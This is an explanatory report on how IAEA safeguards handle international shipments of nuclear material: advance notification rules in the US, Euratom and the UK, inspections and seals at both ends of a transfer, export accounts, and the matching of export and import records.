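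**Transfer of responsibility.** The place and date of this transfer show which state is responsible for the cylinders at each point of the journey. If they disappeared at sea on 5 April, state A would still be responsible for them. The date on the import form also lets the IAEA check whether state B gave notice in time.

The Swiss Federal Office of Energy's *Advance Notification of Expected Transfer of Nuclear Material out of Switzerland* has the same ten fields as Code 7.1. The office's form for shipments between Swiss sites, *Advance Notification of Expected Transfer of Nuclear Material within Switzerland*, has only the first eight. It omits the two fields on the transfer of responsibility because Switzerland remains responsible throughout.

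### Which details can be provisional

States often have to give notice before they know every detail. Paragraphs 92 and 95 require the notice to identify the material, but require its expected quantity and composition only "if possible". For example, if an enrichment plant has not finished filling all eight cylinders by 1 March, State A could give the planned weights in the notice and the measured weights in its inventory change report.

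Both forms also require a description of the containers only if the information is available, and they allow an approximate number of items. The export form requires the shipment identification data and the place of destination within the receiving state only "if known". The IAEA may therefore learn from the exporter only which country will receive the material, and have to wait for the import notice to find out which plant.

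Most of the dates are also estimates, and the state can correct them with a notice of delay. The export form makes no such allowance for the receiving state, the means of transport, the packing date and place, or the point where responsibility passes. The IAEA could not plan an inspection before export without the packing date and place.

Neither form has a field for the price, the contract number or the intended use of the material. This fits the rule that the IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs, though knowing the intended use could help the agency judge whether a purchase makes sense.

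A more practical weakness is the lack of a common reference number. State A can enter a shipment number on the export form, but the import form has no field for one, so the IAEA has to match the two notices by the states, the material, the number of items and the dates. This is easy for a single delivery. But if the enrichment plant sent eight identical cylinders every two weeks, several shipments could be in transit at once, and only the dates would distinguish their notices. A delayed ship could then make it hard to tell which import notice belonged to which export.

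The state authority signs both forms, but the plants have most of the information, so the authority has to get it from them before the IAEA's deadline. In Switzerland, the person responsible for safeguards in the material balance area completes the form. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants, requires exporters to give it written notice of shipments above one effective kilogram to non-nuclear-weapon states (*§ 75.43 Circumstances requiring advance notification*).

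## How does the information get from a nuclear plant to the IAEA?

The companies that hold most of the information needed for an advance notice have no agreement with the IAEA. National law, or Euratom law in the European Union, therefore requires them to inform a regulator, which informs the IAEA.

### United States

Part 75 of the NRC's current regulations (eCFR, *Safeguards on Nuclear Material*) requires American companies to give the NRC written notice at least 20 days before they prepare an export for shipment and at least 12 days before they unpack an import.

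The threshold is one effective kilogram, as in the model agreement. Smaller shipments count together toward the threshold if the company expects to send them to the same country within "any period of 90 days". The word "any" means the period can start on any day, a point the model agreement leaves to interpretation.

The export rule covers only shipments for peaceful purposes to non-nuclear-weapon states. A footnote in the NRC's *Advanced Notification and Expenses* defines that group as every foreign country except China, France, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, which it still lists by that name. A shipment to India therefore needs a notice, even though India has nuclear weapons.

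The American rule on imports is narrower than paragraph 95. A company has to give notice only if the material was under IAEA safeguards in the exporting country immediately before it left. A company must also give notice when it ships material from a safeguarded plant to a site in the United States that is not on the government's list of facilities the IAEA may choose to inspect. Such material leaves the IAEA's reach much as an export would. The only exemption from this domestic requirement is for samples of less than 0.01 effective kilograms each.

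If a shipment or its unpacking is delayed, the company must telephone the NRC as soon as possible and give the new dates if it knows them. A company with an urgent order can ask for a shorter notice period, but the NRC has to approve it. A state doesn't need the IAEA's approval to give shorter notice. The NRC can ask a court for an order or a civil penalty against a company that breaks the rules, and a wilful violation can be a crime.

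### Euratom

Nuclear operators in the European Union notify the European Commission, not their own governments. The rules in force in December 2026 are in *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), which replaced Regulation 302/2005 on 6 July 2025. Operators still use the notice forms from the old regulation, because the new forms apply only from 16 October 2028.

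An export notice must reach the Commission at least eight working days before the operator packs the material. An import notice must arrive at least five working days before unpacking, and no later than the day the operator receives the material.

A German fuel plant has to give notice before sending fuel to France, but not before sending it to the Netherlands. Germany and the Netherlands are among the 26 EU members that share one safeguards agreement with the IAEA, so fuel moving between them stays under the same agreement. France, the EU's only nuclear-weapon state, has a separate agreement.

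The threshold is again one effective kilogram, but Euratom adds up an installation's smaller shipments to the same state over 12 months instead of three. The exporter in the earlier example, who spaced out four fuel assemblies over a year, would therefore have to notify the Commission, even though paragraph 92 would not require notice to the IAEA.

Unlike the IAEA, the Commission can also hold up an export. Some supplier countries sell nuclear material to the EU on condition that they approve its transfer to anyone else. If a shipment needs such approval, the operator may not send it until the Commission confirms that the supplier country has agreed.

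Operators must promptly report any change in the dates of packing, transport or unpacking. This includes a decision to pack early, which the IAEA's template leaves out. If material appears to be lost or is considerably delayed in transit, the operator must send a special report instead.

### United Kingdom

The United Kingdom left the Euratom system at the end of 2020, and its operators now notify the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019) kept Euratom's threshold, including the 12-month count. They originally required notice seven days before packing and four days before unpacking. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 raised these periods to 13 and seven days, according to ONR's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026).

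The British rules on changed plans also follow Euratom's, but ONR's inspection guide defines a "considerable delay" as any delay that affects the date of arrival at the receiving facility. Read literally, this could require a special report for a ship that arrives one day late. That is much stricter than the most natural reading of "significant delay" in the IAEA's template, and it would probably produce many reports of delays caused by bad weather.

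Sites that hold less than one effective kilogram, such as university laboratories, can apply for a lighter regime, under which they don't have to give advance notice but must tell ONR within 14 days after an import or export. There are more than 130 of these sites, according to a speaker in the House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026).

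### How much time the regulator has

The table compares the deadlines for companies with the deadlines for states in the IAEA's template.

| Rules | Who receives the notice | Before packing an export | Before unpacking an import | Period for adding up smaller shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA template | IAEA | 14 days | 7 days | 3 months |
| United States | NRC | 20 days | 12 days | 90 days |
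| Euratom | European Commission | 8 working days | 5 working days | 12 months |
| United Kingdom, until July 2026 | ONR | 7 days | 4 days | 12 months |
| United Kingdom, since July 2026 | ONR | 13 days | 7 days | 12 months |

A regulator needs time between receiving a notice and sending it on, because it may find a wrong weight or a missing date and have to go back to the company. Given the template's deadlines, the NRC has six days for exports and five for imports. If a company's deadline falls on a Saturday, it moves to the following Monday, which leaves the NRC only four days for an export.

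The United Kingdom's experience shows what happens without a margin. As a nuclear-weapon state, it has its own deadlines for notifying the IAEA under its voluntary offer agreement. It must give notice at least ten days before an export leaves its last facility and at least two days before an import is unpacked, according to *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026), the UK government's response to a consultation on the amendment.

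Suppose a British plant packs a shipment and sends it off, both on 15 March. The government must notify the IAEA by 5 March. Before July 2026, the plant had until 8 March to notify ONR, so it could obey the law and still make the country three days late. Under the new rule, the plant's deadline is 2 March. That gives ONR three days, but a weekend can take up two of them, so the government promises ONR only "at least one working day".

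The government had first proposed 15 days' notice for exports and nine for imports. Seven respondents objected to the proposed changes, and several operators did not see why ONR needed longer to pass information to the IAEA. The final periods are a compromise, and they leave little time to correct a mistake when an export is packed just before a weekend.

Unlike the other deadlines, Euratom's export deadline is too short for the Commission to give the IAEA two weeks' notice if an operator waits until the last day. Without holidays, eight working days is 10 or 12 calendar days, depending on the day of the week. Paragraph 92 lets the IAEA and a state agree on different procedures, and the Commission presumably relies on such an arrangement. For imports, five working days equals the template's seven calendar days, so the Commission would have to forward a last-minute notice the day it arrived.

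A less obvious mismatch is that the model agreement adds up everything one state sends to another, while all three systems count each company's or plant's shipments separately. If two fuel plants in the same country each sent a single assembly of 0.93 effective kilograms to the same customer in one month, the total of 1.86 would require notice under paragraph 92. But neither plant would have to tell its regulator in advance if it planned no other shipments there. The regulator would find out from the accounting reports, which American companies must send by the next working day after a shipment and Euratom operators within 15 days after the end of the month. Deliveries of power reactor fuel are rarely this small, however.

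### Why nuclear-weapon states report at all

Paragraphs 92 and 95 are part of comprehensive safeguards agreements, so they do not bind the five nuclear-weapon states. These states are among the world's largest suppliers of nuclear fuel. If they reported nothing, the IAEA would often have only the buyer's report of a shipment.

In letters dated 10 July 1974, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to give the IAEA information on their exports and imports "in the interest of assisting the Agency in its safeguards activities", according to the IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material* (INFCIRC/207). France sent a similar letter in 1984 and China in 1991, before either joined the NPT.

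An addendum, the IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material* (1991), reproduces China's letter in full. The table lists the letter's terms beside those of the model agreement.

| Point | Model agreement and template | China's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Exports covered | More than one effective kilogram, to any state | More than one effective kilogram, for peaceful purposes, to non-nuclear-weapon states |
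| Smaller shipments | Count together over three months | Not mentioned |
| Export deadline | Two weeks before packing | Normally ten days before export |
| Date and place of packing | Required | Not mentioned; the letter promises the name of the organisation preparing the material |
| Destination | Receiving state | Receiving state and company, and the final destination if another country processes the material first |
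| After dispatch | Inventory change report within 30 days after the end of the month | Prompt confirmation of the actual quantity, composition and date |
| Imports covered | All material that must come under safeguards | Only material under IAEA safeguards in the exporting state immediately before export |
| Import deadline | Seven days before unpacking, and no later than the transfer of responsibility | As soon as possible after receipt |

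China's promise gives the IAEA better information about where the material will end up, but it is much less useful for planning an inspection. In the earlier example of a plant that packs its cylinders on 15 March for a ship leaving on 17 April, China could give notice as late as 7 April, 23 days after the cylinders went into their overpacks. Import reports come after the material has arrived, so they help the IAEA close its accounts on the exporting side but give no warning.

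A state with a comprehensive agreement breaks a treaty if it fails to give notice, and the IAEA's Board of Governors can take up the matter. China's reports are voluntary. Its letter records a government decision to provide information, but contains no procedure for late or missing notices and no commitment to continue for a fixed period.

Reporting that a government offers voluntarily can become binding. The NPT did not oblige the UK to make its voluntary offer, but the resulting agreement is a treaty, and the UK government describes the ten-day deadline as one of its requirements. American and British exporters must supply the information their governments first offered voluntarily, and can face penalties under national law if they don't.

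### Sending the notices

States can now exchange safeguards information with the IAEA through a secure website, although the agency's template still refers to cables and telex. According to the IAEA's *State Declarations Portal (SDP)*, the site launched in 2017 and the agency uses it with more than 90 member states and international organisations. In mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force. The two figures do not give an exact rate of use, because a regional body such as Euratom can report for many states at once. Many of the states that do not use the portal probably have little nuclear material and few reports to send.

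The portal carries information in both directions, which suits advance notices because the IAEA has to reply on whether it intends to inspect. Only diplomats at missions to the IAEA and the people responsible for safeguards information in each country can register, so a company still has to go through its regulator. In the United States, a company can still send its notice to the regulator on paper. Part 75 gives a postal address and the hours for hand delivery.

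States send their accounting reports in standard electronic formats, which make them easier to process than notices. *Nuclear Safeguards Reporting System Requirements Specification* (Cain, Kovacic et al., 2018) describes two of these formats, one of which still follows the layout of an 80-column punched card from the early 1970s. Both identify each entry by its material balance area, report number and entry number, so a computer can find one line in a decades-old inventory change report. These formats cover inventories and changes to them, but not advance notices.

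### Protecting the information

Thieves could learn from an advance notice where and when a plant will pack its material. A competitor who saw a year's notices could work out most of the plant's sales, even without prices.

Paragraph 5 of the model agreement forbids the IAEA to publish this information or pass it to other states, companies or individuals. Within the IAEA, only the Board of Governors and staff who need it for their safeguards work may receive it. The IAEA may publish summaries of the material under safeguards if the Board and the states concerned agree.

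National or Euratom rules protect a notice before it reaches the IAEA. The European Commission applies its security rules, including those on classified information, to everything it collects from operators, and may pass the data to the IAEA. In the United Kingdom, an operator and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can agree on a different form or method of sending a notice if the physical protection of the material requires it.

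Euratom also limits what transport companies learn. A carrier normally signs a receipt that states the quantity, form and composition of the material, but for security reasons the receipt can show an identification code instead. The sender and recipient keep the records that explain the code, so a stolen receipt would not reveal what was shipped.

Besides reporting to the IAEA, ONR sends safeguards information to countries that have nuclear cooperation agreements with the United Kingdom, as those agreements require. A supplier country's government may therefore learn about some of a British company's trade, even though the IAEA itself would not disclose it.

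## What can the IAEA do once it has been notified?

Advance notice entitles the IAEA to send inspectors to where a plant packs nuclear material for export, and later to where the buyer unpacks it. Under paragraphs 93 and 96 of the IAEA's model agreement, inspectors may identify and measure the material at both places and seal it before it leaves. They are not allowed to delay the shipment or the unpacking, even if they find something wrong.

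### How an inspection before export works

The model agreement classes these visits as ad hoc inspections, which follow different rules from the routine inspections that make up most of the IAEA's work.

| Point | Inspection of a transfer | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Where inspectors may go | Any place the state has named for packing or delivery | Only locations agreed in advance, called strategic points, and the plant's records |
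| Minimum notice to the state | 24 hours | 24 hours for most plants and stores with plutonium or uranium above 5 percent, otherwise one week |
| Unannounced visits | No provision | Allowed for some inspections |
| Yearly limit | None | One inspection for sites with up to five effective kilograms, and a maximum number of inspector-days for larger ones |

The wider access helps when a plant packs its exports in a building that is not a strategic point. The lack of a yearly limit matters most at small sites. If a research reactor with four effective kilograms of fuel sends some of it abroad, inspectors can attend the packing without using up the site's one routine inspection a year.

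However, inspectors get access only to the two ends of the journey. These rules give them no right to board a ship or open a container at a port on the way. Their access also depends on the notice, because without it the state has not named a place for them to visit.

In the earlier example, state A plans to pack eight cylinders on 15 March, and its notice reaches Vienna on 1 March. Code 4.2.2 of the IAEA's template, *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), requires the IAEA to reply immediately. If the IAEA does not intend to inspect, the plant can therefore learn two weeks ahead that inspectors will probably not come. The reply states only an intention, so the IAEA can presumably still decide to inspect if it gives 24 hours' notice.

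The IAEA can send only inspectors the state has already accepted. The state has 30 days to respond when the IAEA proposes an inspector, so proposing a new one is no help with an urgent shipment.

The inspectors have to arrive on 15 March before packing starts, while they can still weigh and measure the bare cylinders. They are not allowed to operate the plant's equipment, so they ask the staff to lift the cylinders onto the scale. They can also request samples at the IAEA's expense, but its laboratory would almost certainly not finish analysing them before the trucks leave on 17 March.

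Inspectors apply seals last, because paragraph 93 provides for sealing once the material is ready for shipping. They therefore need to be present before and after workers close the overpacks. The state can also request seals, which might help its exporter in a later dispute over whether material went missing before or after departure.

The IAEA has 60 days to send state A a summary of the results, unless the arrangements for the plant set another deadline. For an inspection on 15 March, the summary is due by 14 May, more than two weeks after the buyer plans to unpack the cylinders.

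### Checking a sealed shipment at both ends

According to Nardi's *Transferencias internacionales de materiales nucleares* (1986), a seal is meant to make it difficult to interfere with a container without leaving traces. It does not stop anyone from opening the container.

The IAEA's traditional seal is a small metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Inspectors cut it off and send it to Vienna, where staff compare the marks inside with those recorded before its use. The IAEA has developed a replacement that inspectors can check on site.

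Other seals use a loop of optical fibre instead of wire. With one type, inspectors photograph the pattern of light at the ends of the fibre and compare it with an earlier picture. Another type electronically records the time whenever someone opens the loop.

When the buyer in state B unpacks the cylinders on 26 April, inspectors first compare the seal numbers with those from 15 March. They then check the seals for damage and look for any way someone could have opened the overpacks without breaking them. If everything is in order, they can count and identify the cylinders and rely on the measurements from state A. Avoiding repeated measurements is one of the main uses of seals, according to an IAEA booklet (1985) on how the agency inspects different kinds of plants.

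A broken seal does not prove theft, because a crane or a careless worker can also break one. The booklet's remedy is to measure the material again. If somebody has to break a seal in an emergency, the IAEA must be notified by the fastest means available.

This method has two weaknesses. The first is that an ordinary seal gives no warning during the journey. If thieves opened an overpack on 25 March, the inspectors would discover it on 26 April, 32 days later. That delay may be tolerable for low-enriched uranium, but it would be far too long for plutonium metal, which the IAEA's booklet estimated a state could turn into weapon components in seven to ten days. The states involved, not the IAEA, are responsible for guarding the shipment on the way.

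The other weakness is that a seal can't reveal a substitution made before it was applied. The booklet lists dummy fuel assemblies among the ways a state might conceal a diversion. If inspectors only counted the assemblies before sealing the container, they could seal dummies inside it, and the seal would still be intact on arrival. When seals replace a second measurement, the first one has to be good enough to detect dummies.

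The IAEA may not inspect the plant that made the fuel if the plant is in a nuclear-weapon state. In that case, its first opportunity to measure the fuel is when the fuel is unpacked.

### Which shipments the IAEA checks

The model agreement provides for inspections "if necessary" (paragraphs 93 and 96) but does not define when they are necessary. Under the same agreement, the IAEA is to concentrate on material that a state could readily use in weapons. In 1985 its goal was to check unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium at least every four weeks where a plant held a significant quantity, but low-enriched uranium only once a year. On that basis, a container of fresh mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, should have a much higher priority than the eight cylinders.

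The destination should matter too. If the material is going to a place without IAEA safeguards, the inspection before export is the inspectors' last chance to measure it.

Nardi, who headed a data-processing section in the IAEA's safeguards department, published figures on the shipments that states reported for 1985. The table shows the figures for unirradiated material, with averages calculated from the totals.

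| Material | Shipments | Total weight | Average shipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 42 | 1,051 kg | 25 kg |
| Uranium enriched above 20% | 23 | 231 kg | 10 kg |
| Uranium enriched below 20% | 479 | 1,805 t | 3.8 t |

The average plutonium shipment contained about three significant quantities, so missing even one shipment would have been serious. There were only 65 shipments of plutonium and highly enriched uranium in the year. Inspecting every one at both ends would have taken 130 visits, or two to three a week, assuming the IAEA had access to both.

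These figures count shipments, not inspections, so they do not show how many transfers the IAEA verified. Neither does the IAEA's yearly total of field verifications, because it combines visits of every kind.

In 1994 the United States flew roughly 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan to Tennessee in an operation called Project Sapphire. The IAEA had no right under paragraph 93 to measure or seal the uranium before it left, because Kazakhstan's comprehensive safeguards agreement did not enter into force until 1995.

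The IAEA was due to verify the uranium in the United States instead, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a history and text of the American voluntary offer agreement. That check can establish how much uranium is in the American store, but determining whether all of Kazakhstan's stock was on the aircraft would require measurements or reliable records from the Kazakh plant.

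### Shipping and unpacking go ahead on schedule

Under paragraph 93, no action the IAEA has "taken or contemplated" because of the notice may delay the transfer. The word "contemplated" means that a plant does not have to wait for inspectors who have announced a visit but not arrived. If their flight to state A is cancelled, the plant can pack the cylinders on 15 March as planned. The inspectors could still seal the overpacks the next day, but nobody from the IAEA would have measured the contents.

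Suppose the inspectors arrive on time and find one cylinder 200 kilograms lighter than the notice states. The IAEA can ask state A for an explanation and inspect the cylinder again in state B, but it cannot order the plant to keep the cylinder until someone explains the difference. State A can give that order under its own law, and a government with nothing to hide would probably want to.

Paragraph 18 of the model agreement might offer another way to stop a shipment. It allows the IAEA's Board of Governors to call on a state to act without delay if this is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nobody has diverted material. It is unclear whether the Board could use this power to hold a shipment despite paragraph 93, though one could argue that its decision would rest on the suspected diversion and not on the notice. In this example, the Director General would have to report to the Board,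 and the Board would have to decide, within the two days before the trucks left.

The rule on arrival works the same way, but it often does less harm if inspectors miss an unpacking, because the cylinders will probably stay in the fuel plant's store for a while and can be measured on a later visit. Fresh reactor fuel is harder, because inspectors can't easily reach it once the operator has loaded it into the core.

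### The older rule on exports

The older system, INFCIRC/66/Rev.2, does let the IAEA stop an export. In the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, paragraph 28 lists four conditions, at least one of which must apply:

- The material is going back to the state that originally supplied it, under conditions that allow safeguards to end.
- The transfer qualifies for a temporary suspension of safeguards, for example while another country processes the material.
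- The IAEA has arranged to safeguard the material in the receiving state.
- The material will come under another safeguards system that the IAEA accepts as broadly equivalent. This option is not open for material under safeguards because of an IAEA project.

All four conditions concern the destination or the legal status of the material. None requires the IAEA to weigh or measure anything, so it could approve an export without sending an inspector. Paragraph 28 therefore gives the IAEA a veto over where material goes but does little to ensure that a container holds what the exporter declared.

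The veto can still cause long delays. If the material is going to a safeguarded plant whose design the IAEA has not reviewed, the IAEA has to review the design before the transfer.

Under comprehensive agreements, the exporting government is now mostly responsible for checking the destination, and it must follow the supply rule in Article III of the NPT. If it misjudges the destination or ignores the rule, the IAEA can no longer refuse the transfer.

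### The 1970 negotiations

The IAEA's Board of Governors set up a Safeguards Committee in April 1970 to advise it on the new agreements. About 50 member states took part in 82 sessions between June 1970 and March 1971, according to *The History of the Starting Point* (Vestergaard, 2016).

The main dispute predated the committee. In 1967, Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected that only states without such weapons would have to accept safeguards. As the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation explains, they feared that inspections would disrupt their plants and expose trade secrets, while their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states operated as before. The United States and the United Kingdom responded by offering to open their own civilian plants to the IAEA.

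Ungerer (1971), in *Safeguards*, a collection of articles by five of the negotiators, described the committee's divisions from West Germany's point of view. Some states with little nuclear industry wanted a quick agreement, and their allies would have liked to apply the existing system, which included the veto on exports. Several states with large nuclear industries had signed the NPT but would not ratify it until they had a satisfactory safeguards agreement. This gave them considerable leverage, because the treaty would have been much weaker without them.

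West Germany and Japan also relied heavily on enriched uranium imported from the United States, so a hold on shipments could have left their reactors waiting for fuel. Ryukichi Imai, a Japanese participant, argued that safeguards should discourage diversion rather than try to detect it as it happened, and that inspection was only one part of the system.

The main suppliers weighed strict controls against other interests. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission considered it essential for the IAEA to be able to verify a state's figures independently, but he also welcomed the protection of commercial interests and expected seals to reduce the need for visits. The Soviet participant, Igor Morokhov, praised the inspection procedures for respecting states' sovereign rights.

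These articles mostly describe the IAEA's secretariat as an adviser. Peter Kelly, from the United Kingdom, recalled that delegates often asked the Inspector General for an opinion. Imai thought the secretariat and technical experts had too little time to settle what some of the principles meant, which left much to be decided in the Subsidiary Arrangements.

None of the five discusses the clauses on transfers, so their articles do not show who proposed the ban on delays. Their general positions suggest that the industrial importers had the strongest reason to want it and the suppliers had little reason to resist. A detailed history of the negotiations may contain the answer. According to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997), it was finished in 1984, and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency released it in 1996.

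### Should the IAEA be able to stop a shipment?

The best argument against a veto in 1970 was probably fairness between competitors. A West German fuel exporter would have had to wait for the IAEA's permission and an American one would not, so customers who needed fuel by a certain date would have had a reason to buy from the American exporter.

A veto would also have made international trade depend on how many inspectors the IAEA could spare. The table lists 544 shipments for 1985, more than ten a week. If every one had needed an inspection first, the absence of a few inspectors could have delayed a reactor's refuelling, at great expense to the operator. Approving shipments on paper, as under the older system, would take fewer people, but it would add little when both countries have comprehensive agreements.

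On the other hand, it is odd to let inspectors find a discrepancy and then allow the evidence to be shipped away. They may be able to measure the cylinder again in the receiving state, but by then several companies will have handled it, and each can blame another for the missing uranium. The problem is worse if the material is going to a country where the IAEA has no right to inspect it.

These objections are fairly weak for low-enriched and natural uranium, but much stronger for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The drafters could have allowed a short hold for the last two materials alone, perhaps until inspectors had explained a discrepancy. In 1985 such a rule would have applied to at most 65 of the 544 shipments, or 12 percent, and would have delayed only those with a discrepancy.

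Even the power to stop shipments would work only on those the IAEA knows about. A government that wanted to send plutonium abroad secretly would not tell the IAEA when it planned to pack the material.

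## How is the arrival of a shipment confirmed?

The IAEA treats a shipment as confirmed once the receiving state reports that it has taken over the material. No inspector has to see it arrive. If the material stays under IAEA safeguards, the import entry in the receiving state's inventory change report is enough. If it doesn't, the exporting state must arrange for the receiving state to send the IAEA a separate confirmation.

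### Who is responsible during the journey

Under paragraph 12 of the model agreement, the exporter's safeguards agreement stops covering the material when the receiving state takes responsibility for it. The two states choose the point of handover under paragraph 91.

In the earlier example, state B takes over eight cylinders of enriched uranium at its port on 12 April, and they reach the fuel plant two days later. Suppose instead that state A expected the handover at the port and state B expected it at the plant gate. If a truck carrying cylinders disappeared on 13 April, each state could blame the other, though state A would probably still be responsible because state B had not yet accepted the cylinders.

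If the ship is registered in state C and refuels in state D, neither country is responsible for the cylinders or has to report them to the IAEA. This is convenient for shipping nations, but it means the IAEA can ask only two governments about the journey.

### The export account

When state A reports the export, the IAEA moves the cylinders from the plant's inventory to state A's export account, a list of material that has left the country but that no other state has confirmed receiving. Under Code 8.2 of the IAEA's template, the cylinders stay on the list until the IAEA has confirmation that state B has taken responsibility for them.

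The accounts lag behind events. The table shows the case where both states send their reports on the last day allowed, 30 April for state A and 30 May for state B.

| Date | Where the cylinders are | Where the IAEA's accounts place them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | At sea | Enrichment plant in state A |
| 5 May | Fuel plant in state B, already unpacked | State A's export account |
| 5 June | Fuel plant in state B | Fuel plant in state B |

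The same uranium can also appear in the accounts twice. If state B reported the import on 20 April and state A waited until 30 April to report the export, the IAEA would add the cylinders to state B's inventory immediately, and they would be in both inventories for ten days.

Material can stay on the export account for much longer if it goes to a state with a small quantities protocol. Such a state may report its imports only once a year, so the IAEA could wait about a year for confirmation even if everybody meets the deadlines. The amounts are usually small, though.

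Some states with agreements under the older system, INFCIRC/66/Rev.2, used a simpler method, which Nardi describes as a joint notification. The shipper signed a standard form, and the recipient countersigned a copy, which then went to the IAEA. Because both signatures were on one document, the IAEA did not have to match two separate reports.

### Material that leaves safeguards

For material that leaves safeguards, paragraph 94 requires the separate confirmation within three months of the handover. This applies, for example, when the receiving plant is in a nuclear-weapon state and the IAEA does not inspect it. If state B's fuel plant were one of these, the confirmation would be due by 12 July, six weeks later than an inventory change report. State A must arrange the confirmation because its safeguards agreement cannot bind another government. It therefore has to get state B to promise the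 confirmation, preferably before the cylinders leave.

Confirming arrival is useful even when the IAEA will no longer follow the material. Without confirmation, a state could remove uranium from its accounts by claiming to have exported it to a country outside safeguards, and then keep it. A report from the receiving government makes that much harder, unless the two governments are working together. The confirmation is weak evidence of the exact quantity, because the model agreement does not require it to include a new measurement.

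Exporters have their own reasons to want confirmation. The United States has exported more than 380,000 tonnes of nuclear material to over 45 countries since the mid-1950s, under agreements that forbid military use, according to *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics* (Dessaules, Meehan and colleagues, 2018). If an exporter cannot show where its material arrived, it will find it hard to check whether the buyer kept to the agreement.

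### Loss or delay on the way

The state must immediately report a possible loss or a significant delay in a special report under paragraph 97. Under Code 3.5.2 of the template, it sends the report by cable, telex or telephone, followed by a letter.

This is stricter than the rule for losses inside a country, which gives the state 72 hours to report them. The arrangements for each plant also set limits below which a loss needs no special report. Paragraph 97 has no minimum, so on a plain reading a state would have to report a lost ten-gram plutonium sample, even though the shipment was too small to need advance notice. If the IAEA asks for more details, the state must reply immediately or as soon as it can, compared with 30 days for questions about ordinary accounting reports.

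A weakness of relying on states to report losses is that they can report only the losses they know about. Plants ship cylinders of natural or low-enriched uranium about 15,000 times a year, and it may take several weeks before anyone notices that one is missing. Both estimates come from Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, quoted in *Evaluating Safeguards Use Cases for Blockchain Applications* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2018). A government that has stolen the material itself also has no reason to report the loss.

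A failed delivery can be harmless but still leave the accounts wrong. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, includes an exercise about a fictional state called Neptune. Two weeks after reporting an export, Neptune learns that the ship had mechanical trouble and returned without delivering the material. The material is back in Neptune but still recorded as exported, and no import report will ever clear that record. Neptune would presumably have to correct its original report.

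### How the IAEA matches exports with imports

The IAEA checks incoming reports for errors and loads them into a database. A program then lists the reported exports, searches the receiving country's reports for the corresponding imports, and marks each export as matched when it finds one. According to Nardi, the matching criteria are strict enough to make a wrong match very unlikely.

Frazar and colleagues explain that the IAEA runs this automated matching about every 14 days and that its staff review the results. If state B reports the eight cylinders on 30 May, the IAEA should have a chance to match them by mid-June.

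For the program to work, both states have to describe the material in the same way. The IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* (2001), a model for the reporting part of the Subsidiary Arrangements, requires both reports to use the same batch name, of at most eight characters, and the same four-character description. For a full 30B cylinder, the description would be OGRB, where O stands for a solid, G for hexafluoride, R for a cylinder of that size and B for pure, stable material.

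The importer must also report the exporter's weights, even if its own measurements differ. Suppose the enrichment plant records 1,540 kilograms of uranium in a cylinder and the fuel plant measures 1,530. State B reports 1,540 kilograms as received and enters the ten-kilogram difference separately.

This rule makes matching easier, but a match shows only that both states have recorded the same shipment. It does not confirm that the cylinder held 1,540 kilograms, because state B copied that number from state A. To detect missing material, the IAEA needs either the separate entry for the difference or a measurement by its own inspectors.

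The entry for the difference is only as accurate as the plant's measurements. Plants' measurements generally met international standards in 2019, but 21 material balance areas had biased or poor measurements or poor accounting, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020).

IAEA staff search by hand for the partners of any records the program could not match, except those for very small amounts. They can use clues that would not satisfy the program's criteria, such as similar weights and plausible dates. *The Application of Expert System Techniques to International Transit Matching* (Costantini, 1990) points out that the right report is often hidden in a long list of other transactions. In January 1989 the IAEA replaced its purely manual method for international transfers with software that helps staff search these lists.

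**Asking the states.** The IAEA sends two kinds of list:

- **Import communications** go to receiving states every quarter, if there is anything to report. They list shipments that other states say they have sent there.
- **Semi-annual statements** cover the position on 30 June and 31 December and are due within three months of those dates. They list a state's exports that the IAEA could not match, as well as imports that other countries reported from that state but that match none of its exports.

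The lists show each government only the transfers in which its trading partners reported it as the sender or recipient. A state that disagrees with a statement has 30 days to tell the IAEA. Inspectors follow up on the remaining cases where necessary.

If state B never reports the eight cylinders, its report is overdue from 31 May. State A may not receive the statement about the unmatched export until 30 September, 197 days after the cylinders left the enrichment plant. An import communication may arrive sooner, but it goes to state B, the country that failed to report.

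### How many records match

Nardi published results for international shipments from 1982 on. The 1986 figures run to the end of May, and the percentages in the last two columns are shares of the matched records.

| Year | Export records | Matched | Unmatched | Matched by machine | Matched by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 19,600 | 19,304 (98%) | 296 | 2,995 (16%) | 16,309 (84%) |
| 1983 | 20,116 | 19,940 (99%) | 176 | 2,824 (14%) | 17,116 (86%) |
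| 1984 | 20,295 | 20,042 (99%) | 253 | 5,474 (27%) | 14,568 (73%) |
| 1985 | 20,670 | 18,806 (91%) | 1,864 | 5,416 (29%) | 13,390 (71%) |
| 1986 | 3,533 | 1,663 (47%) | 1,870 | 720 (43%) | 943 (57%) |

The IAEA eventually matched almost all the records, mostly by hand. The rates for 1985 and 1986 are lower mainly because of timing. Many shipments from late 1985 still had no import report in May 1986, because the journey takes weeks and the importer then has up to two months to report. The unmatched records from September 1985 or earlier involved amounts far below a significant quantity.

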